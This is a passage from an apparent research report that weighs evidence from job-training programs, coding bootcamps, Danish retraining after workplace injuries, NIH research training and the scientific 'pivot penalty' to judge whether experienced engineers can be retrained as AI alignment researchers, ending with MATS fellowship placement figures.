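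If WorkAdvance had trained every applicant, and those it turned away had gained nothing, the average gain in years 2 and 3 would have been about $390 a year instead of $1,965. Admitting weaker applicants might also reduce the gain for everyone else, because employers would have less reason to trust the program's judgment. Katz and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the model would work with looser screening. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment have since created preparatory programs for people not yet ready for the main one.

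For alignment programs, the upper limit on qualifications is as important as the lower one. A program with both would turn away engineers who could not do the work and those an AI company would soon hire even without the program. Competitive fellowships tend to favor the second group.

People's employment history may matter too. Seven years after the lottery, Kanengiser and Schaberg found gains of about $3,200 a year for people who had been out of work for one to six months when they enrolled, and $2,800 for those out of work longer. They found no significant gain for people who had a job or had left one within the previous month. The differences between these groups could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that employed engineers would benefit as much.

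### Coding bootcamps

Of these programs, coding bootcamps are the closest in subject matter to alignment retraining, but the evidence on them is weaker. They teach programming in a short, intensive course, usually to beginners. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey of more than 3,000 graduates in which 79% had jobs and earnings had risen by an average of 56%. The survey had no comparison group, so neither figure measures the bootcamps' effect. In Britain, where the government has invested heavily in bootcamps, *Who's coding?* (Miltner, Kadar-Satat and colleagues, 2026) examined who attends them and why, because there was little evidence on whether the industry's claims about jobs and salaries were true.

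A randomized trial of a bootcamp for women in Argentina and Colombia found that the program improved their coding skills and made them more likely to have technology jobs. The follow-up was too short to show whether the women stayed in those jobs or advanced.

Much of the other research is about LaunchCode, a US nonprofit whose original program combined 20 weeks of evening classes with a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks. In *Disaggregating the Effects of STEM Education and Apprenticeships on Economic Mobility*, Jabbari, Chun and colleagues compared accepted and rejected applicants and found that the accepted ones later earned more and were more likely to work in science or technology.

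LaunchCode did not admit people by lottery, so the researchers used entrance-exam scores as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects who gets in but has no other connection to later earnings. Exam scores probably don't meet that condition, because people who do well on the exam may also do better at work with or without the course. If so, part of the estimated gain is selection bias. Comparing applicants just above and just below a pass mark would be more convincing.

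The apprenticeship may be the most valuable part. Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues found similar, modest increases in technology employment after four years for people who completed only the course and those who also completed the apprenticeship. But the increase in income was nearly twice as large for the apprentices. They had contacts at an employer and a chance to be kept on permanently, though they may also have already been stronger candidates.

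LaunchCode later created a full-time version at community colleges, with coaches for students. Chun and colleagues found that its participants were about five times as likely to finish the course as similar people in the original evening program, and about twelve times as likely to finish the apprenticeship. This comparison wasn't randomized either, and people who can study full-time differ from those who can't. Still, it suggests that engineers who study alignment research in the evenings may struggle to finish. A full-time program would make finishing easier but would cost them much more in lost pay.

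A trial of the Pursuit Fellowship could have provided better evidence. Pursuit, a New York nonprofit, trained low-income adults as software engineers and reports that their annual earnings rose from about $18,000 to more than $90,000. It set out to design a randomized trial with the research groups J-PAL and WorkRise, but its account (Pursuit, 2025) describes only the design and the obstacles and has no results. Pursuit chose the applicants it thought most likely to succeed, which was hard to reconcile with assigning places at random. Some employers also had their own hiring arrangements with the program, which left fewer applicants to randomize. An alignment fellowship would face both problems, particularly if individual mentors choose whom they work with.

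Most of these studies follow people who trained before AI could write much of the routine code that employers used to give to junior programmers. Employers likely need fewer beginners for that work now, so the studies probably overstate how well someone starting a bootcamp today would do. Pursuit now recruits for an "AI-Native" program. Experienced engineers would not compete for those entry-level jobs, but the employers MATS Research interviewed expected AI to take over routine research work too.

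### What happened when others copied the programs?

WorkAdvance was partly an attempt to reproduce the success of the Sectoral Employment Impact Study. Per Scholas reproduced it with new trainees and a broader curriculum. It raised trainees' second-year earnings by about a third in the first trial, when it mainly taught computer repair, and by 26% in the second. The other three WorkAdvance providers had much less consistent results, even with substantial outside help.

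Kanengiser and Schaberg report that some providers needed more than a year to put parts of the model in place. Madison Strategies was new to Tulsa when the trial began and had to find employers and training partners there. It has since dropped all but two of the classes it taught during the trial, because most were a poor fit for local jobs.

Later programs had mixed results, according to Katz and colleagues. A manufacturing program in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%. Three health-care initiatives, two of them in San Diego and Seattle, had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Their participants received barely more training than the control group, and the initiatives seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. A college program in Arizona substantially increased health-care qualifications but had not raised earnings by the third year. Project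 QUEST's gains took longer than that to become clear, so it may be too early to call the Arizona program a failure.

Year Up is the best evidence that a program can work in many places. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026), which also summarizes Year Up's eight-site urban trial, reports that Year Up participants were still earning 30% more in the seventh year. One organization ran all eight sites, whereas the WorkAdvance providers were separate organizations that had to learn the model. For alignment, this favors expanding a program that already works over starting several new ones, though the comparison involves only a few programs.

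Expanding a program can also mean that trainees take jobs other people would have had. Katz and colleagues describe a large French experiment in which people given job-search help partly displaced other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sectoral programs reduce this risk by choosing industries with plenty of vacancies. An alignment program's field is already fixed, so its growth depends on employers creating new positions.

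Per Scholas now operates at six sites in the United States. Both of its completed trials took place in the Bronx, where it had spent years building relationships with employers. A trial under way outside New York should show how much of the program's success depended on those relationships.

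## What does a full change of profession cost, and who gains from it?

Most of the sectoral programs prepared people for jobs that take a few months of training. Entering a profession that requires a degree takes years, and economists have rarely measured what that does for experienced workers. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) does so by following Danish manual workers who had an accident at work, some of whom then took a degree. The degree gave most of those who retrained a well-paid job instead of a life on disability benefits. But the researchers estimate that it would have barely raised the incomes of healthy workers, who could have stayed in their trades.

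### A quasi-experiment among injured workers

After ninth grade, young Danes can go to high school or spend three to four years learning a trade. Some trade certificates also qualify their holders for a related degree program. A carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's program in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener must first complete three years of high school. In the metal trades, welders have direct access to higher education and blacksmiths do not. People choose their trade at about 16, on average 27 years before the accident, so few can have chosen it with a later injury in mind.

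The data cover 14,481 accidents between 1998 and 2017 that official assessors judged to have reduced a worker's earning capacity. All the workers had held full-time jobs for three years beforehand. The typical worker was a 43-year-old man with a trade certificate. Earnings fell by about 40% after the accident and barely recovered.

Humlum and colleagues compared injured workers who had direct access to a degree with injured workers who did not, concentrating on craft workers such as carpenters and electricians. They gave more weight to people without access who resembled those with it in age, pay, schooling, type of job and severity of injury. Across all trades, according to the 2023 draft of *Changing Tracks*, this weighting lowered the share of women in the group without access from 55% to 24%, compared with 19% in the group with access. The results changed little when the researchers used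 a much simpler weighting.

The comparison would still mislead if carpenters were more able or adaptable than blacksmiths. Humlum and colleagues therefore ran placebo checks, which look for differences between the groups where access to a degree should not matter:

- At 16, the two groups had similar school grades, and their parents had similar education and incomes.
- Workers who had no accident earned similar amounts with and without access. Only about 1.5% of them started a degree over the following ten years.
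- The two groups had similar kinds of injuries and spent a similar amount of time in the hospital.
- After temporary injuries, which did not lead people to retrain, the groups had similar earnings.
- Workers over 55 did not retrain even when they could, and those with access did no better after an accident than those without.

The checks on temporary injuries and older workers are the most persuasive, because if carpenters coped better with accidents for some reason other than education, they should have done better in those cases too.

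### From access to the effect of a degree

Ten years after the accident, workers with access were about 10 percentage points more likely to have started a degree. They also earned more, by an average of about 10% of their pre-accident earnings. That average includes all workers with access, most of whom never took a degree.

Take 100 injured workers with access and 100 without. Ten more people in the first group start a degree, and the group as a whole earns about ten former salaries more per year. If access helped only those ten people, each of them gained about one full former salary:

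10% of former earnings ÷ 10 percentage points = 0.10 ÷ 0.10 = 1.0, or 100% of former earnings

This is the effect on people who retrained only because they had access, about 9% of the injured craft workers. Another 6% would have retrained anyway, and 85% would not have retrained even with access. Those in the 9% averaged 31 years of age and 11 years of work experience, so they count as mid-career here. They had also done better at school than the workers who would never have retrained.

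The division assumes that access raised earnings only by leading people to take degrees. That would be false if, say, employers found it easier to give injured carpenters a desk job. Dividing by 0.10 multiplies any such error by ten, so if carpenters earned 2% more for some other reason, the estimated effect of a degree would be 20 percentage points too high. The placebo checks make a large error unlikely but can't rule out one as small as 2%.

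The estimate may be too high. Humlum and colleagues calculate that without a degree, all of these workers would have ended up on disability benefits. Yet assessors had judged that they had lost only 17% of their earning capacity on average, compared with 38% for those who would never have retrained. If at least some of them would have found other work, as we would expect with such moderate losses, the true gain from a degree is less than a full salary.

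### What happened to those who retrained

Most injured workers did not retrain, even when they had direct access to a degree. In the 2023 draft, 13% enrolled within ten years because of the accident, while the published appendix uses a retraining rate of 15%. Almost nobody took short courses instead.

Those who retrained spent much of their time in education for about six years after the accident. The degrees take three to four years, and the rest probably went to recovery and later starts. More than 80% of those who started a degree finished it, and about 80% of those who retrained ended up working full-time.

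Retrained workers who had jobs ten years after the accident earned 25% more than before it (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 44%). The figure is almost identical in the draft and the published version. It is consistent with the gain of one full salary. If 80% of the retrained work and earn 125% of their former pay, the group as a whole averages 100% of that pay, compared with nothing from work if they had stayed on benefits.

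The 25% compares the same people's pay before and after, though, and pay usually rises over ten years anyway. Humlum and colleagues matched each injured worker with an uninjured one of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation and industry. The uninjured workers who still had jobs ten years later earned 21% more than at the start. People who spent years earning a degree therefore ended up earning only about 3% more than similar uninjured workers.

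### Starting at the bottom of a new pay ladder

Retrained workers earned much less than the average for their new occupations. Humlum and colleagues used the average earnings of people of the same age, sex and education in those occupations to predict a raise of 77%. By that estimate, a worker who had earned $40,000 would have gone on to earn about $71,000, but the actual figure was about $50,000. The same method predicted a 27% raise for the uninjured matches, who received 21%, so most of the gap for retrained workers is probably not an error in the method.

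The main reason is that the retrained workers started again as beginners. About two years after graduating, they earned within 2% of other recent graduates in the same occupation, although they were 38 on average, compared with 30, and had nine more years of work experience. Employers seem to have paid almost nothing for those extra years, even though many of the degrees were in a field close to the worker's old trade.

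An engineer who moves into alignment research could lose seniority in the same way. Experience building large systems may help from the start in empirical work, but an employer hiring for research taste might still treat the engineer as a junior researcher. The Danish data cover only the early years in the new profession, so they don't show whether experienced entrants later advance faster than younger graduates, which would make the loss temporary.

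### What a person gives up

The opportunity cost of retraining is the value of the best alternative a person gives up for it. The injured workers gave up little because their alternative was disability benefits, whereas a healthy carpenter who takes the same degree gives up years of wages.

Humlum and colleagues estimated what would have happened if these workers had retrained without an accident. They could not observe this directly because healthy workers rarely enrolled, so they started from the outcomes of the injured workers who retrained. When a retrained worker was on sick leave or disability benefits because of the accident, they substituted the outcome of a matched uninjured worker. They also replaced the generous retraining benefit with the ordinary student grant.

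The table shows how a degree changes income and public finances over a working life, compared with the alternative. Later amounts are discounted at 6% a year. The figures for injured workers come from the 2023 draft and those for uninjured workers from the published appendix.

| | Injured worker | Uninjured worker |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the degree | Disability benefits | Staying in the trade |
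| Worker's income | +$200,000 | −$19,000 |
| Government budget | +$277,000 | −$43,000 |
| Total | +$478,000 | −$62,000 |

Public spending on education for injured workers pays for itself four times over, a result that the published paper repeats. Uninjured workers' lifetime income falls by about 4%, and the government loses about $1.20 for every extra dollar it spends on their education.

In the text of the published appendix, Humlum and colleagues write that an uninjured worker's lifetime income would be 0.7% higher and that the government would lose $1.60 per dollar, but the amounts in their table give the figures above. The same sentences appear in the 2023 draft, so they may predate the final calculation. With either set of figures, the worker ends up about as well off as before and the public pays for the degree.

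This estimate is less certain than the one for injured workers because it describes something that hardly ever happened. The researchers think it probably overstates the benefit of retraining, since some of the workers would have fallen ill even without the accident. But they also generally assume that effects stay constant from the tenth year until retirement, so the calculation would miss part of the gain if retraining kept making workers' pay grow faster after the tenth year.

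In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (2025), Humlum recommends retraining for disabled or displaced workers "but not for employed healthy workers." Other Danish results also suggest that it matters what workers would do without retraining. Nursing assistants can train as nurses, but nursing is physically demanding too, so a degree does not solve the problem an injury creates. Few injured care workers took a degree, and access to one did not detectably raise their earnings. Among unemployed people, according to Chicago Booth's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?*, classroom training helped those whose occupations were at risk of moving abroad. After two years, it had added almost no working hours for people from occupations at less risk, such as nurses and firefighters.

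*Reskilling and Resilience* (Humlum and Plato, 2025) estimates that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that their partners benefited as much. Much of this gain may come from avoiding a life on disability benefits, so employed engineers should not expect anything similar.

### Why so few people over 40 retrained

Retraining fell steeply with age. The American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), a summary of the published study, reports that roughly 30% of injured workers in their 20s and 30s went back to school, compared with 7% of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50. The study's 2023 draft gives 6% for ages 40 to 50.

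Older workers have less time to benefit from retraining. Someone who has an accident at 32 and starts a new career six years later can work in it for 27 years before retiring at 65, compared with 14 years for someone who has the accident at 45. Humlum and colleagues still estimate that retraining would have paid for itself for about a third of workers in their 40s.

The researchers also estimated how much the next middle-aged worker to retrain would have gained over a lifetime. Their estimate was $110,000 in a March 2023 draft and $75,000 by August, with wide confidence intervals, so it is only a rough guide. Counselors and caseworkers told them that many older workers did not know which programs were open to them. Cutting the commute to a college by an hour would have raised enrollment by about 3 percentage points. Because so few people over 40 tried to retrain, the low rates are weak evidence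 about whether they could learn a new profession.

The workers with the most to gain tended to enroll first. As a program expands, it draws in people who benefit less, until retraining one more person costs more than it yields. Humlum and colleagues estimate in the published appendix that this happens once about 38% of injured workers are retrained, up from 33% in the draft. If engineers behave the same way, those who already seek out alignment training are likely to gain more than those a recruitment campaign would have to persuade.

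### How far the results apply to engineers

Six years is a poor estimate of how long retraining an engineer would take. Carpenters who became construction architects had to move from physical work to desk work, after an injury that left their thinking unaffected, while engineers already do desk work. Alignment employers also do not require a particular degree. The lack of interest in short courses is also weak evidence about engineers, since a few weeks of classes would not qualify a carpenter for a profession that expects a degree.

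About 66% of the retraining degrees were in the same broad field as the worker's old job, compared with 6% if people had chosen at random. Humlum says that no craft workers or coal miners took programming courses. This pattern supports directing software engineers toward empirical alignment work, where they can use what they already know, much more than it supports turning them into theorists.

Danish workers also had unusually generous help. Tuition was free, and those who qualified for the retraining benefit received about $2,700 a month, or 50% to 80% of their former earnings. The disability benefit paid the same, so studying did not reduce their monthly income. Even so, about 85% did not retrain. Free courses alone are therefore unlikely to persuade many employed engineers to retrain, because they have more to lose.

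Retraining that leaves an engineer slightly poorer could still be worthwhile if the research is valuable enough. But if the engineer's pay does not rise, higher earnings won't cover the cost of retraining, and either the engineer or a funder has to bear it. The field also loses the work the engineer would otherwise have done. If that work was building safety measures into a company's products, retraining the engineer as a researcher adds only the difference in value between the two jobs.

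## What happens when trained professionals move into research?

Retraining for research is harder to plan than retraining for a profession such as architecture, because nobody can list in advance everything a researcher will need to know. The best evidence that it can work comes from young doctors who trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, during the Vietnam War. A few years at the NIH made them considerably more likely to become researchers. The evidence is less encouraging for people who already do research and move to a new subject, since their work tends to have less influence after a large move. Mid-career engineers do not closely resemble either group.

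### Research training for young doctors

The NIH began its Associate Training Program in 1953. It brought recently qualified doctors to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two to three years to do research under established investigators. They could also take evening courses in basic science, and many treated patients in the research hospital on campus.

After 1967 the government drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, and time at the NIH counted as military service. The program therefore attracted many people who might never have considered research. About a fifth of eligible graduates applied in 1963 and perhaps four fifths in 1971, although the second figure is anecdotal. Anthony Fauci, who went on to direct the NIH's infectious-disease institute, said that without the program he would probably have been practicing medicine in Manhattan.

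*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who applied to the program between 1965 and 1975. All had passed an initial screen of their academic records and come to the campus for interviews. The study compared the 1,929 who joined with the 1,146 who did not. Historians had thought the unsuccessful applicants' index cards no longer existed, until an NIH archivist found boxes of them in 2015. The researchers traced almost all the men's careers up to 2017.

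The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of the program after adjusting for differences between the two groups before they applied.

| Outcome | Participants | Other applicants | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
| Publications over a career | 78 | 37 | +63% |
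| Citations over a career | 5,131 | 1,988 | +75% |
| Trainees who later won a major NIH grant | 0.76 | 0.21 | +61% |

The estimates for publications, citations and trainees also adjust for the fact that doctors who go into practice have little chance to publish. They therefore suggest that the program made people more productive in research, as well as more likely to enter it.

Azoulay and colleagues describe participants as twice as likely to take a research job, but this refers to odds. A rise of 17 percentage points from a base of 46% makes someone about 1.4 times as likely to enter research. The program had 229 trainees at its peak in 1973. If 69% of them went into research, that would be about 158 people, but with an effect of 17 points, only about 39 did so because of the program.

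### Could hidden differences explain the gains?

The applicants who got in had published more, come from medical schools with more research funding and applied to more of the NIH's institutes. To adjust for these differences, the researchers estimated each man's chance of joining the program from those and other facts known at the time. They gave more weight to men who joined despite a low estimated chance or didn't join despite a high one.

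Suppose an applicant had an 80% chance of getting in, based on his record, but did not. In the simplest version of the method, he counts as 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 people because he is a rare example of how a strong applicant fared without the program. An unsuccessful applicant with a 20% chance counts as 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 people. After this weighting, the two groups had similar school backgrounds, honors and early publications. The weighting reduced the gap in career publications from 92% to 63%.

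Weighting can balance the groups only on recorded traits. Interviewers may have noticed curiosity or persistence that never appeared on an index card. No record of offers survives, so the comparison group could include men who turned down a place because research did not interest them. If such hidden differences alone would have raised the share of participants entering research by 8 percentage points, the true effect on their first jobs would be 9 points rather than the estimated 17.

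A real lottery could have settled the matter, and the government did assign draft numbers by lottery in some of these years. But applicants whose numbers came up were no more likely to join the program, probably because most could postpone their service while they studied. The researchers had to rely on less direct checks:

- Among applicants with no publications, about whom interviewers had little evidence, the program's effect on later publications was at least as large.
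- Hidden differences would have to be 1.5 to 2.3 times as important as the measured ones to explain away the gains in publications, citations, patents and grants.
- Participants did much more laboratory research for the rest of their careers, as the NIH had trained them to do. Interviewers could hardly have picked people for a style of research that most of them had never tried.

Interviews may also reveal less than interviewers think. In 1979 a legal order forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students whom it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. That makes it less likely that NIH interviewers could spot future scientists. But it doesn't address differences in how much the applicants wanted research careers, which seem the more serious problem. The program probably turned some doctors into researchers, but the adjusted figures may be too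 high.

The results also depend on what applicants could do instead. Many applicants who did not join got research training elsewhere, and participants spent only about six months longer in training overall. For men who applied in 1973–1975, the program still raised entry into research by about 14 percentage points, but its estimated effect on career publications fell to 15% and could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that good research training had become available elsewhere. An alignment fellowship could also have less effect as other good training becomes available.

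### How much carries over to engineers

The participants were young doctors who worked for years with some of the leading scientists in their field. They applied at an average age of 26, usually about two years before starting, so few had more than a year or two of professional experience. A 38-year-old engineer with a mortgage and a senior job is in a very different position.

The doctors also gave up little to take part, because most expected to spend two years in military service anyway. Like the injured Danish workers, they had much less to lose than a well-paid engineer.

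Alignment fellowships are also less intensive than the NIH program. They usually last some months, and a participant may see a mentor only part of the time. Doctors who stayed at the NIH for three years later published 106% more than the comparison group, while those who stayed for two published 49% more. Supervisors may have kept the most promising trainees for the extra year, so this is weak evidence that a longer stay helps. It is still a reason not to expect a three-month fellowship to have the same effect as a two-year program.

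Skilled people with no research record can become productive researchers after supervised practice, and this does carry over to alignment. A doctor's training helps with both treating patients and studying disease, much as an engineer's skills help with both building products and running experiments on models.

There is little evidence on whether this works equally well later in a career. *Predictors of academic career progression among early career physician-scientists* describes 108 doctors from a Chinese cancer center who went abroad for research training between 2010 and 2017, at an average age of 37. Afterward, 55% won at least one national research grant. But 82% already had both a medical degree and a PhD, so most were already researchers when they went. The 55% figure also doesn't show how much the training improved their chances of winning a grant.

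### Do better mentors produce better researchers?

The NIH program might have worked because of the mentors, courses, other trainees, contacts or prestige, and Azoulay and colleagues could not separate their effects. Prestige alone is an unlikely explanation, since it would not have changed the kind of research people did.

Stronger evidence on mentors comes from a quasi-experiment in Germany, where the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome professors from universities in 1933. Some mathematics departments, such as Göttingen's, lost many of their best people, while others lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared how doctoral students in these departments fared before and after the dismissals. Raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in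 a top journal and 10 points more likely to eventually become a full professor.

The students had not caused the dismissals, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that the best students choose the best supervisors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of one-to-one mentoring, because a department that loses its leading professors also loses lectures, seminars and connections. Unlike engineers who retrain mid-career, doctoral students also spend years in a department and have no earlier profession to draw on. Still, the result is a reason to consider carefully who supervises engineers who need to acquire research taste, though this is difficult in a field with few senior researchers.

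### What happens when researchers change subject

Most of the doctors who joined the NIH program had not done research before. Far more data exist on established researchers who pivot, or move away from the subjects of their earlier work. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured pivots in 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as "The pivot penalty in research."

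Their measure compares the journals that a new paper cites with those that the researcher's papers cited over the previous three years. Each set of citations becomes a list of counts, one for each journal. Pivot size, written Φ, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

Φ = 1 − (earlier · new) ÷ (‖earlier‖ × ‖new‖)

The dot means multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results. The double bars mean the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

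Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A 80 times and journal B 60 times, and a new paper cites only journal B, 20 times. Then:

Φ = 1 − (80 × 0 + 60 × 20) ÷ (√(80² + 60²) × 20) = 1 − 1,200 ÷ (100 × 20) = 0.4

If the new paper had cited A and B in the same 4-to-3 ratio as before, Φ would be 0. If it had cited only other journals, Φ would be 1. Fairly large values are normal; the median among 2020 papers not about COVID-19 was 0.60.

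Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest 2.2% of the time. Part of this gap exists because the people who make large pivots differ from those who make small ones, so the researchers also compared papers by the same person. A person's smallest-pivot papers were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of their work, and their largest-pivot papers were 1.8 points less likely. The gap within one person's work is therefore 3.9 points, about three quarters of the gap across all papers.

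The same pattern appears in other outcomes. Preprints, which are papers posted before a journal accepts them, were less likely to reach a journal if they involved a large pivot. Patents cited the largest-pivot papers 43% less often than the smallest-pivot ones. Large pivots were also especially rare among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers by citations, the opposite of what we would expect if pivoting were a gamble with a small chance of a breakthrough.

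The penalty also held at every career stage. It was slightly steeper for more senior researchers but still strong for those at the very beginning. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more hits overall, but large pivots still did worse than small ones in those teams.

### Missing expertise or unfriendly readers?

A newcomer's papers may have less influence because they are weaker or because readers discount work by outsiders. Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist who joined a study of prisons during the pandemic, takes the second view and blames a bias in scientific culture against people who explore other fields.

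Hill and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar readers cause the pivot penalty by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal at around the same time. The penalty became about 28% less steep, whereas it should have mostly disappeared if unfamiliar readers caused all of it. Reputation therefore seems to matter, but much of the penalty probably has another cause. Investors, who are unlikely to care about an inventor's standing among specialists, also valued patents with the largest pivots 29% less than those with the smallest.

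Missing expertise is a plausible cause. Large-pivot papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways but drew less on a field's established combinations. The most influential papers usually contain a lot of conventional knowledge and a little that is unusual. Newcomers seem to bring the unusual part without enough conventional knowledge, which reading and an experienced co-author could partly supply.

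*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports criticisms of Hill and colleagues' paper by an evaluator recruited for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. The evaluator praised the data but thought the paper did too little to explore the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised other possible explanations for the results, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want to publish, and questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of by field. The last objection is the weakest, because Hill and colleagues got similar results when they used fields. They also tried several periods for counting citations, which partly answers the point about timing. The first objection is harder to dismiss, since a less-cited paper on a neglected problem may be worth more than a well-cited paper on a crowded one.

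### When events made researchers move

People may choose to pivot because their old research has stalled, and this could explain weak results after the move. Hill and colleagues therefore studied 13,456 papers retracted between 1975 and 2019. They followed about 147,000 researchers who had cited one of these papers before its retraction and compared them with researchers who had cited another paper from the same journal and year.

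After a retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once, average pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

These drops are suspiciously large for such small moves. Across all papers, the hit rate falls by about 5 points over roughly the full range of pivot sizes. At that rate, an increase of 0.025 would lower it by only about 0.13 points, a third of the observed drop. Retractions probably hurt these researchers in other ways, such as by discrediting work they continued to do. People may also do worse when they have to move than when they choose to. In either case, the retraction results are a poor guide to what would happen to an engineer who retrains voluntarily.

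COVID-19 drew researchers toward a new subject instead of driving them away from an old one. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it, and their authors had moved unusually far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82. These papers were too new to have many citations, so they were judged by the past hit rate of the journals that accepted them.

COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers, but they did much worse when their authors had moved further from their earlier work. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots ended up in worse journals, on average, than papers on other subjects whose authors had stayed fairly close to their earlier work. Strong demand for research on a subject therefore helped newcomers, but those from distant fields lost most of that advantage.

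### Does the penalty apply to alignment?

An engineer who has never published has no earlier citations, so Φ is undefined and none of these hit rates applies directly. The patent results are more relevant, because many inventors are engineers at companies. Inventors' smallest pivots produced hits 8.0% of the time and their largest 3.8%, with pivot size measured by the technology categories of the patents they cite. This drop was smaller than in science.

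Citations are also a poor measure of how much a piece of work helps alignment. An engineer might build a reliable test for deceptive behavior that a company runs on every new model but nobody ever cites. Large-pivot patents also have lower market value, which suggests that the penalty extends beyond citations to practical value. But investors value what a company can sell, which can differ a good deal from what makes AI systems safer.

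A young field can still penalize newcomers from distant subjects, though the penalty might be smaller because there are fewer established results to master. The penalty in science has grown steadily over five decades, which fits the idea that accumulated knowledge makes entry harder. But even with COVID-19, which nobody had studied before 2020, researchers from nearby subjects had a clear advantage, presumably because they already understood viruses, epidemics or intensive care. Alignment is similar in that its questions are fairly new but much of its empirical work depends on machine learning, a large and technical subject.

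For this reason, how far the new work is from the old probably matters more than whether someone formally changes field. Empirical alignment work would be a small pivot for an engineer who already trains language models and a larger one for an engineer who has spent ten years on payment systems. The Danish results on retraining close to an old trade also support this.

The measure also mainly captures early work in a new subject. Because it covers only the previous three years, a researcher who keeps working on the new subject soon stops counting as having pivoted. Hill and colleagues leave open whether people should give up after a disappointing pivot or persist and build expertise. The low hit rate for large pivots is therefore a reason to expect weak early work from many newcomers, but it does not show that they will never become good at the new subject.

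### Paying scientists to change direction

If large moves are risky, funders may have to pay people to make them. The NIH sometimes invites proposals on topics it chooses, and *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Even a small change of topic required substantial funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*, scientists responded much more to invitations close to their current research.

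The exact price of redirecting scientists is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, in which Myers estimated that a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference," would take an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds. The published abstract gives no dollar figure. The American Council on Science and Health's (ACSH) summary of a draft mentions awards only about 65% larger, and adds that many scientists went back to their main interests when the money ran out. The two amounts are too far apart for either to serve as a budget for alignment.

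Most of the scientists in this study had their own laboratories, equipment and research programs, and the money paid for research rather than higher salaries. Most engineers have no research program to give up. Persuading an established machine-learning professor to switch to alignment could therefore cost more than recruiting a senior engineer, even though the professor would need less research training.

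Targeted funding may still be worthwhile at high prices. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. A generous alignment fellowship could attract stronger engineers in the same way, though not all of them would need it.

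## How reliably do alignment training programs produce researchers?

Most people who complete MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, seem to work on AI safety afterward. It is much less clear how many would have done so without it, because MATS's alumni surveys leave out rejected applicants. There is even less evidence about experienced engineers.

### What participants do

Alignment courses consist of reading and discussion. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs them online, and participants can usually keep their jobs while they take one. In skills bootcamps, people write code. At ARENA, a full-time bootcamp in London that lasts about a month, participants build and train neural networks, examine the insides of language models and finish with a project. Mentored fellowships give people research to do under supervision. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, the company's researchers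 supervise projects for several months.

MATS, also a mentored fellowship, ran a 10-week program in Berkeley and London in autumn 2026. It paid fellows $5,000 a month, gave them $8,000 a month for computing and covered their housing and meals. According to MATS's guide for applicants, most fellows work on their own project, which they plan with their mentor in the early weeks. A staff research manager also coaches them. They write a research plan and later present a poster to other safety researchers. About three quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding, according to MATS's announcement of its summer 2026 program.

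Many people take several programs in a row. One research manager, described on MATS's staff page, left a physics PhD in 2018 to become a software engineer. He took an introductory safety course in 2024 and the ML4Good bootcamp in 2025, then became a MATS fellow. All three programs could count him as a success, so adding their placement figures would overstate how many researchers they produce.

MATS made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). This is one of 31 short analyses of how MATS selects fellows, dated May 2026. They have no byline or named publisher, but they almost certainly come from inside MATS, because they draw on confidential application records and mention by first name the employee who runs its applications. The notes on method suggest that an AI coding tool wrote at least some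 of the text, and several conclusions contradict the tables beside them, so the figures below come from the tables.

### Where MATS fellows end up

In the call for applications to its ninth program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its summer 2026 announcement, MATS reported about 80% for alumni in general, which is a stronger claim because recent graduates have had less time to find work. MATS did not explain in the announcement how it counted. Both figures also cover more than technical alignment research, because MATS trains people for policy and security work too.

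MATS's 2024 alumni survey is easier to check. It received replies from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four MATS programs, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%, or 56 people.

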